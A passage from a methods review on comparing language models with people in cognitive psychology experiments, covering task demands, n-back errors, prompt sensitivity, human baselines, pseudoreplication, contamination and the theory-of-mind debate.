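$$\text{demand gap} = \log\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}},$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ is the accuracy with the less demanding method and $p_{\text{high}}$ the accuracy with the more demanding one. Suppose a small model gets 60 percent right when it picks from a list and 30 percent when it writes its own answer. Its gap is 1.25. A large model that gets 90 and 80 percent has a gap of 0.81.

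One comparison was between writing an answer and choosing one. The models completed number patterns and answered trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost \$13 together and the chair costs \$10 more than the coat. (The answer is \$1.50, but \$3 comes to mind first.) The other comparison was between asking a model for a judgment and reading the judgment from its probabilities. To read a judgment of grammar, a researcher checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" or to the same sentence ending in "chairs". To ask for the judgment, the researcher shows the model both sentences, numbered, and requests the number of the more grammatical one. The model then has to interpret the question, compare the sentences and match its answer to "1" or "2".

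Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally shrank as models grew, although it stayed flat in the Pythia family on the reasoning tasks. The statistical test supported the prediction for number patterns, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for the trick questions, where larger models chose the tempting wrong answer. Within a single model, an ability also appeared earlier in training when tested with the less demanding methods.

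Guessing complicates the comparison between writing and choosing. A model that knows nothing gets about half of its two-way choices right and almost none of its written answers, so guessing alone creates a gap, which is larger in weak models. Guessing interferes less with the comparison between asking a model and reading its probabilities. For grammar, guessing gets 50 percent right with either method, but the evidence only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.046). For word prediction, Hu and Frank compared probabilities, so guessing played no part, and the evidence was clearer (p = 0.005).

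The best method for comparing models with people depends on the claim being tested. Reading a model's probabilities is usually better for finding out whether it is sensitive to grammar at all. If the claim is that models answer questions as people do, the models should answer questions too, because that is how the participants were tested. Many commercial models' probabilities also can't be read, because the providers don't release them.

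### Doing the wrong task correctly

A low n-back score seems to mean that a model has lost track of the letters. Hu and Lewis had models name the letter they were comparing, to check whether it came from two places back or somewhere else. In 1-back, all eight models found the right letter every time. In 2-back, the weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, found it 9 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 51 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 99 percent.

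When given 2-back instructions, Qwen performed the 1-back task almost perfectly, naming the letter one place back from the start of the sequence to the end. It did this even after seeing a complete solved sequence of 24 letters.

Given the sequence K, T, K, R, R, F, D, R, D from the earlier 2-back example, such a model would answer "match" only at the second of the two adjacent Rs. It would miss both real matches and give one false alarm, on a lure, so six of its nine answers would be right. A researcher who saw only the answers could easily conclude that the model had a weak memory confused by recent letters, even though it remembered everything it needed for the task it was mistakenly doing.

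Models in the middle of the range began correctly and then drifted from the task. Gemma 2 27B started with 2-back answers, but 1-back answers became more common about halfway through the sequence. To test whether its own mistakes caused this, Hu and Lewis wrote its earlier answers for it. The more 1-back answers they included, the more often it continued with 1-back, while correct answers influenced it much less.

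Misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain models' errors. Llama 3.1 70B evidently understood it, since even under 9-back instructions it gave the highest probability to the letter nine places back. But it found the right letter less often as the distance grew, down to 57 percent of the time in 10-back. It reached 72 percent after Hu and Lewis gave it solved sequences for every distance from one to ten.

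They also tried practice of the kind people get, with short sequences and a correction after each one. To pass, a model had to get two sequences in a row right within ten attempts. Qwen never passed. Gemma improved slightly on 2-back and got slightly worse on 3-back. Llama's accuracy on 3-back was 62 percent after this practice, compared with 93 percent after one long solved sequence. Copying the human procedure therefore isn't always the best way to prepare a model. Practice is meant to make sure participants know what to do, and a model may need a different kind of help to understand the task as well as they do.

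Another format helped nearly every model but changed the task. Hu and Lewis had the models write out the current letter and the letters before it at every step, and even the weak models improved greatly. People don't have time to recite the recent letters whenever a new one appears. The format also spells out what "two back" means, so we can't tell whether the models improved because the instruction was clearer or because they had a place to keep track of the letters.

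### Thirty wordings of the same task

Even when a model understands a task, small changes in wording can change its score. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, wrote three versions of each instruction and combined them with ten layouts that differed in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. They tested six models on five tasks with all 30 combinations. When one wording put either Qwen2 7B or Llama 3.1 8B at least ten points ahead of the other, the probability that another wording reversed the order by at least ten points was 0.16. A ranking of two similar models from a single prompt is therefore not very reliable.

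Some differences from people were too large for that to be the likely explanation. In a card-sorting task, participants have to work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when it changes. People get 70 to 80 percent right, while the models averaged between 27 and 44 percent across the 30 wordings. In the flanker task, participants respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignore its neighbours. When the neighbours call for a different response, people are right 93 to 96 percent of the time, and the models were right about 40 to 60 percent of the time. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble ignoring the neighbours or finding the middle. A person sees five letters in a row, but a model may receive the string as one or two tokens, so finding the middle could be a demand only in the text version.

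They did not let the models write out their reasoning, because people answer the flanker task in under half a second, too quickly to deliberate. This restriction makes sense for a speeded task but would be unfair for a logic puzzle that people could work on for as long as they liked. The published version, *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), concludes that reasoning models often don't fully overcome the weakness in controlling attention and switching rules.

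Large collections of experiments standardize the wording. *CogGym* converts every experiment into a common markup language, using a partly automatic process that people check. All 50 of its models therefore get the same version of each experiment, but that version could still have a flaw that affects them all.

### What the text version leaves out

Hou and colleagues list the changes they made to each of their 13 tasks to make it work as text. For six of the tasks, these changes removed much of the original but kept the name.

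| Task | What people do | What the model gets | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | Repeat digits they have just seen or heard | The digits, still in view | Timing, forgetting, lists that lengthen with success |
| N-back | Press a key for each letter | All earlier letters and answers, still in view | Timing, practice, adaptive difficulty, key presses |
| Stroop | Name the ink colour of a word and ignore the word | The word and a written label for its colour | The ink itself, response times |
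| Go/no-go | Press a key for one colour and hold back for another | Colour words, answered with PRESS or WITHHOLD | The deadline, the urge to press |
| Word-list learning | Recall a list over several rounds and after delays | The list, still in view, with labels for the delays | Real delays, forgetting |
| Wagering | Bet sweets on their own answers | The same choice with no sweets | Anything to win or lose |

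In the go/no-go task, most of the colours call for a press, so people get into a rhythm and have to stop a movement they have already begun. For a model, writing WITHHOLD is a response like any other. The Stroop task is hard for people because they can't help reading the word, and the ink colour takes longer to name. The text version changes this task in a similar way, because the word and the colour are both given as text and any difficulty lies in using the right one.

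Digit span is the clearest example of a score that measures something different in models than in people. In the human test, the examiner presents a list of digits, the person repeats it, and the lists get longer until the person fails. The average adult manages about seven digits forwards and five backwards. The models that de Langis and colleagues tested repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly. The digits were still in the prompt, like the letters in the 2-back test, so the models' score measures how accurately they can copy rather than memory.

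For the same reason, Hou and colleagues say that their digit-span scores are not estimates of capacity. The backward score is more informative, since reversing a list takes some work even with the list in view. Most of the models de Langis and colleagues tested could reverse between 11 and 20 digits. That is a rough limit on the length of list they can reverse, but it doesn't measure how much they can hold in memory.

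Adaptive difficulty also matters, because an examiner who lengthens the list after each success finds the length at which a particular person begins to fail. With fixed lengths, a strong participant may get everything right and a weak one everything wrong, so the test reveals little about either. Researchers could easily restore adaptive difficulty for models, since it only requires a rule for choosing the next list.

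Response time has no such simple replacement for models. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compares how people and models respond to words they have met before. People took 648 milliseconds to sort words into categories at first and 539 after repetition. For models, the study measured the change in a word's probability. Milliseconds and probabilities can't be compared directly, so the study compares only the direction of each effect and whether it depends on the time since the last repetition. Repetition helped both people and base models (those trained only to continue text), but the effect depended on the delay only in people.

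Hou and colleagues did not give the text versions of their tasks to people, so a difference between their models and the published human data could come from the models, the rewriting, or both. Giving the rewritten tasks to a few hundred people would separate these possibilities and would cost little compared with testing 54 models.

### Letting the model's choices change the task

Many text versions also fix the course of the experiment in advance. The model reads a transcript of what a participant saw and did, and predicts the participant's next response. *Mini-Psych-Agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this replay. The transcript continues with the participant's actual response whatever the model would have done, so it may record that "you" chose option A when the model would almost certainly have chosen B.

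Cao and colleagues built MindGym, a set of 25 interactive tasks in which the model's actions determine what happens next. They compared this with replaying a transcript, using four tasks and two models. During replay, the action a model proposed differed from the one in the transcript 43 to 53 percent of the time, depending on how its memory was set up. In a planning task, the model that played freely faced different second-stage options from the replayed one in two thirds of the rounds. Replay can also hide the n-back drift that Hu and Lewis found, because a researcher who fills in the correct answer after every letter won't see a model led astray by its own mistakes.

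In an interactive task, researchers can also decide what a model remembers. Cao and colleagues compared five arrangements: no record of earlier events, the full record, the last six events, the six events most similar to the current one, and summaries of earlier stretches plus the latest events. In n-back, GPT-5.6 Luna had a balanced accuracy of 49.7 percent with no record and 77.5 percent with the full one. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on matches and non-matches, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50 percent. The last six events worked slightly better than the six most similar ones, as expected in a task that depends on order.

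Limiting how many events a model can see comes closer to a memory test than leaving every letter in view, because the model loses information. But a model with a six-event window has perfect access to the sixth event and none to the seventh, whereas human memory becomes less reliable gradually and mixes up items. The researchers also choose the limit, so the result shows how well a model performs with a given amount of memory, not how much it can remember.

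Interaction also makes comparison harder, because a model can reach situations that no participant faced and for which there may be no human answers. For each task, Cao and colleagues trained a small network on data from more than 500 people to estimate how likely a person would be to take each action. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Luna looked more human in n-back with no record than with the full record. Without the record, it answered "non-match" 96 percent of the time. People give that answer on most trials, so a model that always gives it gets a high likelihood without doing the task, and would even score better than the average of real people. Across tasks, Cao and colleagues found that memory improved the likelihood score mainly by making choices more predictable.

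MindGym is still text-based. It doesn't record response times, and nobody has collected human data on its text interface. It is therefore most useful for tasks that involve choices and their consequences, such as gambling and learning from rewards, and less useful for the Stroop task, where the conflict is partly visual.

### When help becomes coaching

In the grammar study, people had far more practice than the model. They completed 40 trials with feedback, including sentences of the hardest type, while Chinchilla needed only two easier sentences and no feedback. This answers most of the objection that researchers coach a model when they add examples until it succeeds. Lampinen also used several sets of examples, so the result did not depend on one lucky prompt.

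The objection is stronger when a researcher tries a hundred prompts on the test items and reports the best result. Experimenters refine their instructions in pilot studies, and Lampinen argues that a fair comparison may therefore require refining the prompt too. But they run pilots before the experiment, with different participants. The equivalent for a model is to choose the prompt using separate items and keep it fixed during the test.

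Help is also questionable when it performs part of the task being measured. For example, a researcher studying memory has to let both the model and people recite the last few letters, or let neither do so.

Testing both people and models with and without help, such as examples, would help show whether a model has trouble understanding a task or doing it. Suppose people get 55 percent right on a text version without examples and 70 percent with them, while a model gets 30 and 68 percent. Comparing people who saw examples with a model that didn't gives a gap of 40 points. When both are tested under the same conditions, the gap is 25 points without examples and 2 points with them. The model would then be much worse than people at working out what the task is, but about as good at doing it. A single comparison would have missed one of these findings.

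The table lists the conditions that researchers can match and the differences that remain.

| What to match | How | What researchers cannot match |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Use the participants' wording where possible, try several paraphrases and report the spread | People's knowledge that they are in an experiment |
| Practice | Give both sides examples from outside the test, and check that both understand the task before scoring | The way each side learns from practice |
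| Response format | Ask both sides for the same kind of answer, and report token probabilities separately | Pressing a key, or stopping oneself from pressing it |
| Memory | Remove earlier items for the model, or leave them in view for people | Gradual forgetting |
| Time to think | Allow written reasoning only where people had time to deliberate | Milliseconds, so compare the shape of an effect and not its size |
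| Difficulty | Use the same rule for making items harder | A common scale, if one side never fails |
| Course of the task | Let each side's choices determine what comes next | Identical histories, once the choices differ |

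## Participants, items and statistics on both sides of the comparison

Even when people and a model take a test under the same conditions, the result depends on which people and models took part and which questions the researchers chose. Many studies include no people. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) covers studies that test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Only 17 of those studies, or 34.7 percent, compared models with people on the same task.

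### Which people set the standard

Whether a model has reached "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* put people and models on one scale of ability, using technical and scientific tests. The average person came out at 0.55, a skilled generalist at 1.54, an expert in the field at 2.54, a committee of experts at 2.97 and the top performers at 4.53. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, scored 2.81, which is above a single expert but below a committee.

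Theories of memory and attention are about people in general, so they are the natural comparison group for most cognitive experiments. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

Tests of professional skill need experts, and researchers must decide how to combine their scores. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills, paid biologists \$200 a task and used their average score. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, paid 24 researchers to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours and used the best human attempt at each task, which is a higher standard. If experts' scores follow a normal curve, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean expert, and the best of five is 1.16 above. A fair comparison therefore matches a model's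 average with the human average, or its best attempt with the best of the same number of human attempts.

A study can have many participants but few per question. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked 80 native speakers of English whether sentences were grammatical. To keep the session short, each person judged only ten of the 80 sentences, ten times each, so each sentence had ten human judges. Ten is plenty for a sentence everyone rejects, but if 70 percent of all speakers would accept a sentence, an estimate from ten of them is typically off by about 14 points. Small samples also make it harder to estimate the noise ceiling, the best fit any model could reach. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks*, which deals with people rating texts, found that the usual one to five raters per item are often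 too few and that researchers often need more than ten.

Excluding participants also changes the human standard that models are compared with. Dentella and colleagues mixed in two very easy sentences, one of them "Red is new door the", and dropped 14 further participants who got any of these wrong. Leaving out inattentive people makes sense, but the check was itself a judgment of grammar, so dropping those who failed it may also have raised the human score. Researchers don't drop models for careless answers. Reporting the human results with and without the excluded participants would show how much the exclusions affect the comparison.

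### Participants who use a chatbot

Some online participants now get their answers from a language model. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August 2025, paying them \$1.25 for five minutes or \$2.50 for ten, and recorded what they typed and pasted. The share with signs of AI use ranged from under 10 percent on the platform Prolific to over 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Everyone had an approval rate above 98 percent on their platform, so a high approval rate did not rule out AI use. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, but the difference between platforms is too large to be explained by detection errors. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites an earlier survey in which 34 percent of participants on a major platform admitted to using AI.

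These figures are for written answers. Anyone could consult a chatbot while solving a logic puzzle, but hardly anyone could during a 2-back test that shows a new letter every few seconds. If people get 70 percent right, a model gets 90 percent, and a fifth of the participants copy the model's answers, the "human" score rises to 74 percent. Copying distorts a comparison of errors even more, because the human data then contain the model's own mistakes, which makes the model look human-like.

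Ordinary attention checks do little to detect AI use, since language models pass them easily. A video check may still work. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites one that 98 percent of Prolific participants passed, compared with only 17 percent of AI agents. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among Prolific participants they had asked to avoid it. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, the quality of the answers fell. *ABC-Bench* used screenshots of the experts' work and compared their submissions with answers from models. By contrast, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) let its 424 participants use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. This makes its results a poor baseline for how people think, though a sensible one for what they achieve with their usual tools.

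Readers can judge a human baseline only if researchers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores, the resources they could use, and any differences from the model's test. A report of a psychology experiment should also include participants' pay, any exclusions, and precautions against participants using AI.

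### A hundred runs are not a hundred participants

Researchers who run one model a hundred times and analyze each run as a separate participant are making a mistake that Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls pseudoreplication. The runs share every parameter and differ mainly in which tokens the program sampled, whereas a hundred people differ in memory, education and habits. Repeated runs are more like the 40 answers one person gives after reading 40 sentences, which all count as data from a single participant.

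An invented example shows how this comparison can go wrong. A hundred people answer ten questions, and 75 percent of them get each question right. A researcher runs a model a hundred times at temperature 0 and gets the same ten answers every time.

| Questions | People correct | Model correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that the model solves | 75% | 100% | +25 points |
| Four that the model fails | 75% | 0% | −75 points |
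| All ten | 75% | 60% | −15 points |

There are 1,000 answers on each side. A standard test that treats them all as independent gives

$$z = \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{\sqrt{0.675 \times 0.325 \times \left(\frac{1}{1000} + \frac{1}{1000}\right)}} \approx 7.2,$$

where 0.675 is the share of correct answers on both sides together. The p-value is about $8 \times 10^{-13}$, so the model seems to be worse than people beyond any doubt. Yet if it had happened to solve two of the four questions it failed, it would have scored 80 percent, and the same test would have found it significantly *better* than people (p = 0.007).

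The researcher wants to know about this kind of question in general but has only ten examples, so the proper calculation uses the ten differences in the table: six of +25 points and four of −75. Their mean is −15 points with a standard error of 16, which gives $t = -0.92$ and p = 0.38. The data are compatible with anything from a model 52 points behind people to one 22 points ahead.

More runs would not have helped. With $I$ questions and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the average difference is roughly

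$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{I \times R}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is how much the difference between model and people varies from question to question, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is how much the model's answers to one question vary from run to run. The formula leaves out the uncertainty in the human scores, which is small with a hundred people. Extra runs shrink only the second term, which is already zero in this example. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that counting repeats as separate observations shrinks the standard error by about the square root of their number but doesn't change the estimate, so the mistake is hard to spot. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that at temperature 0, a researcher can make the p-value as small as they like by adding more repeats.

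Even at temperature 0, answers can still vary because of rounding differences in the computation, changes to the provider's machines and unannounced updates, according to Lin. Using temperature 0 also doesn't show how the answers would change with different wording. Repeated runs at a higher temperature show how likely the model is to get each question right, but they don't increase the number of questions.

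*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on two games that reward guessing what an opponent will do. It counted 2,099 runs, from four model families, as participants alongside 251 people. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less than people in this game over about 50 runs, with a p-value of $3.58 \times 10^{-64}$. This is strong evidence about Gemini 2.0 Flash with that prompt against that opponent, but almost no evidence about language models in general, because all of those runs come from one model and so count as one observation.

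The uncertainty is much greater where Sohail and colleagues compared group averages. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking earned more, with a correlation of 0.74, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.06 to 0.95 because there were only eight groups. Six of those groups came from just three models, each given two prompts, so the eight were not fully independent.

### Models from the same family

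Testing more models helps only to the extent that they differ. Dentella and colleagues tested three successive OpenAI systems, the second of which was built directly on the first. Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers deliberately derive some models from older ones, and that text written by older models also gets into the training data of newer ones.

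A standard formula gives an idea of how much this matters. If the results of any two models in a family have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ models from that family are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten models with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2. For a claim about language models in general, one model from each of five families is much better than ten versions of the same model.

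The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that treats items and families as samples from a larger population. For a condition effect measured across many models, it could be

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + u_{\text{item}} + v_{\text{family}} + w_{\text{model}},$$

where $x$ is 1 in one condition and 0 in the other, and $\beta_1$ is the condition effect. The last three terms allow some items to be harder than others, and some families, and some models within a family, to be better than others. If the size of the effect also varies between items or families, the equation needs terms for that as well, or the result will still look too certain.

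This kind of analysis needs many models. Lin suggests about 20 for stable estimates, and advises researchers with fewer than five independent models to describe their results without generalising beyond the models they tested. With only one model, a simpler method is to average its runs on each item and compare the items, as in the example above. Most studies can then support a claim like "GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game", but not the same claim about language models in general.

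### When the test is in the training text

Contamination means that a model's training data included a test or something close to it, as was probably the case for GPT-3 and the Linda problem. Classic psychology experiments are especially prone to contamination because textbooks and websites print the questions with the answers.

Models can use shortcuts to answer even new questions. In one item from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. If "small" becomes "large", the answer changes from the suitcase to the trophy. By 2020, models got over 90 percent of the items right. Ivanova reports that researchers then deleted the first half of the sentences, so that nobody could know the answer, and models still did better than chance. They were partly relying on which words tend to go together. Stricter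 scoring counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both versions right, which also lowers the expected score for guessing from 50 to 25 percent.

What a result means depends on the choice of control, as in a dispute over the grammar study. The three models had answered "yes, grammatical" 75 percent of the time, and Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models could hardly tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and Levy (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, compared the probabilities that models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentences, and concluded that models match human judgments well. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this held people and models to different standards, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the new analysis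 compared sentences in pairs.

The same group then added the missing controls in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025). They compared "a glass of cold water" with "a glass of water cold", which is ungrammatical, "cold tears", which is odd, and "cold laptops", which is nonsense. Across eight models, nonsense lowered the probability more than bad grammar did, and oddness lowered it about as much as bad grammar. So a low probability alone doesn't show that a model has detected a grammatical error. A comparison can still isolate grammar if both sentences are equally sensible and use equally common words.

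### The theory-of-mind dispute

The best-known argument about contamination began in early 2023. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models false-belief stories, in which a character has good reason to believe something untrue. In one example, someone reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn she has never seen before, and the task is to predict what she thinks is inside. Children usually start to pass such tests at about age four. GPT-3.5 did very well, and Kosinski claimed that the newest models had reached the level of nine-year-olds.

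Kosinski wrote new stories, so the model couldn't have memorised them word for word. But the test is famous, and Ivanova thinks OpenAI may well have included it among GPT-3.5's training tasks. No people took Kosinski's version. He also included no stories in which the character knows the truth, so a model that always chose the label would have passed.

Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, altered stories of that kind by making the bag transparent, having a friend tell the character what was in it, or having her fill it herself. GPT-3.5 still chose the label. When Kosinski added such controls, the model's accuracy fell from 90 to 35 percent. GPT-4 later scored 90 percent with the controls, but the stories and Ullman's alterations were already public and widely discussed, so Ivanova regards the result as uninformative.

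Many people took Ullman's results to mean that the models were only matching patterns. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed one phrase at a time to find exactly where the models failed. They used 14 stories about transparent containers, sampled 20 answers to each, and treated the story as a source of variation in the analysis.

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
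|---|---|
| Nothing (the container is transparent) | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| ... and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| ... and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 apparently failed to infer that someone who reads the label on a clear container also sees and recognises what is in it. Pi and colleagues argue that knowing what people learn from looking is a crucial part of theory of mind, rather than an auxiliary demand that could have hidden a real ability. They conclude that what GPT-4 did was more than pattern matching but less robust than what people do.

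These results are now out of date. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (January 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's principles, because his own had been online for years. The models solved most of them. Claude did better with reasoning than without it on six stories and worse on none, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.03 on a sign test).

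Every model still failed on two of the seven types of alteration, except that GPT-5 got half marks on one of them. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and described this in its reasoning summary as a classic false-belief task. The answer was wrong, presumably because the flower was in plain view when Adu came back. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they can't picture the scene. Contamination seems at least as good an explanation, since a model that recognises a famous test may give the standard answer.

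### Why people should take the altered test too

De Haan and colleagues had no human group for the altered stories, so nobody knows whether people find the two difficult types easy, and it is risky to assume that they do. Pi and colleagues report that people were also relatively unsuccessful on the transparent-container story when Strachan and colleagues tested them in 2024. Readers may skim over the word "transparent", or assume that a story wouldn't mention a label unless it mattered. An alteration that looks trivial to the researcher can therefore make a question harder for people as well as models.

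The useful figure is how much further the model's score falls than people's. If an alteration takes a model from 90 to 60 percent and people from 95 to 70 percent, the model has lost only five points more than they have, and most of its drop comes from the question. Without the human scores, the same drop could be mistaken for proof that the model had memorised the original. The alteration also has to disrupt the associations in the original item. Ivanova warns that replacing "trophy" with "prize" leaves them intact.

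Better controls can show that a model's failure was misleading, as well as its success. In the comparison by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 did about as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). But it failed a test about tactless remarks when asked whether the speaker had known that the remark would hurt. Lin reports that GPT-4 succeeded when the researchers instead asked whether it was more *likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, so it had probably failed by avoiding a definite answer. LLaMA2-70B had passed the original test, but it also answered that the speaker hadn't known in stories that implied the opposite, so it had passed by always giving the same answer.

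More recent studies use tasks in which a memorised answer is of little use. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), people and models had to make someone else believe something, in some tasks through actions rather than conversation alone. In the tasks that required action, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about six times lower for false beliefs than for true ones. People also found false beliefs significantly harder.

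In the games that Sohail and colleagues used, the right move depends on what the opponent has just done. GPT-5's earnings in the inspection game did not differ significantly from people's. GPT-5 outperformed people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. The researchers had replaced the move names with the letters J, Q and Z because models have habits in the ordinary game. The human standard was fairly narrow, though, because the participants were 18 to 36 years old and had three seconds to choose each move in rock-paper-scissors.

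## Studies of answers and errors: what counts as a human-like pattern

Researchers mean different things when they call a model's answers human-like. Some look only for about the same score from the model and the participants, while others look for the same mistakes on the same items. The table lists six standards, roughly from weakest to strongest. Its examples come from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and try to ignore its meaning.

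| Standard | What has to agree | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The overall share of correct answers | Which condition the errors fall in |
| Same direction of effect | A conflict between word and colour causes more errors | How many more |
| Same size of effect | The conflict adds about as many errors | What the wrong answers are |
| Same errors in each condition | Each kind of mistake, such as reading out the word, is equally common | Which items cause the mistakes |
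| Same ordering of items | The items that are hardest for people are hardest for the model | How much the answers to one item vary |
| Same spread of responses | Answers to each item vary as much between runs as between people | The process behind the answers |

The order is only rough, since a model can meet a later standard and fail an earlier one. It might make the most errors on the same items as people do, but make five times as many errors on every item.

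### Equal scores

Equal accuracy is the easiest standard to meet, partly because researchers often accept a difference that isn't statistically significant as evidence of equality. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) asked people and three models whether "yes" or "no" is the more common English word. The correct answer is "no", which appears about thirteen times as often as "yes" in a large collection of news. The answer was correct for 28 percent of the people, 35 percent of Gemini's runs and 19 percent of Claude's. Neither Gemini nor Claude differed significantly from people, so the study counted both as human-like. But with only 58 answers each from people and Claude, Claude's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 points below people's to 7 points above. The study also scored "yes" and "both are equally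 common" as wrong, so people and a model could get the same score while making different mistakes.

Models and people can also have similar average scores but quite different strengths. Hou and colleagues found that models repeated 75 percent of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33 percent for people. When asked to reverse three digits, the models were correct 61 percent of the time and people 96 percent. The average across the two tasks is 68 percent for the models and 64 percent for people.

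### Effects in the same direction

A condition effect in the same direction is better evidence, because a model can't produce one just by roughly matching people's overall accuracy. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) changed the subject matter of problems while keeping their logic the same. For example, people tend to accept the invalid argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers, because its conclusion is true. They are much less likely to accept the same argument about dogs.

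Lampinen and colleagues wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to people and five models, none newer than 2023. On very simple inferences ("If puddles are bigger than seas, then..."), nearly all the answers were right, and subject matter made no detectable difference to accuracy. On arguments like the one about roses, people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. People and models also did better on the Wason task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over, when the rules were realistic, though for two models the improvement was only marginally significant.

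On arguments, the similarity between models and people went slightly beyond the direction of the bias. People tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whatever its logic, but they judged arguments with unbelievable conclusions more carefully. Three of the five models had the same lopsided bias.

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' bias. The models may have copied mistakes that people made in the training text. Or the bias may help them predict text, because most of what people write is believable. People could have acquired their own bias in a similar way, since they mostly reason about familiar situations. The effect would go in the same direction under either explanation, so finding it doesn't help to choose between them.

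In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and looked for that answer in the responses of people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. In one problem, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is day 59, but day 30 comes to mind first.

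| Who answered | Correct | Tempting mistake | Another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (last version tested) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models rarely made the tempting mistake, because they mostly gave evasive or irrelevant answers. Two early versions of GPT-3 got 15 percent of the problems right, but nearly all of these were of one type, which a model could solve just by repeating the most common number. For example, if two machines make two widgets in two minutes, five machines also make five widgets in two minutes. Larger models made the tempting mistake increasingly often, and the last version of GPT-3 made it more often than people did. The mistake largely disappeared with ChatGPT.

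ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 came closest to people in accuracy, but the last version of GPT-3 came closest in how often it made the tempting mistake.

ChatGPT usually wrote out its working, but this seems to explain little of its improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give only the shortest possible answer, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95 to 88 percent, and GPT-3.5's did not change significantly. The last version of GPT-3 also did much better when they gave it examples of solved problems of the same type, so ChatGPT may have learned from similar problems in training. Both this study and the one on content effects tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

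### When the mistakes disappear

Grander and colleagues gave newer models a version of the Wason task. A check-in agent has to enforce the rule that passengers flying abroad must show a passport. One passenger is flying to London, another is flying to Boston, a third shows a passport and a fourth shows an ID card. The agent needs to check only the London passenger's document and the ID-card holder's destination. In English, 19 percent of people chose exactly these two checks, while Gemini chose them in 100 percent of its runs.

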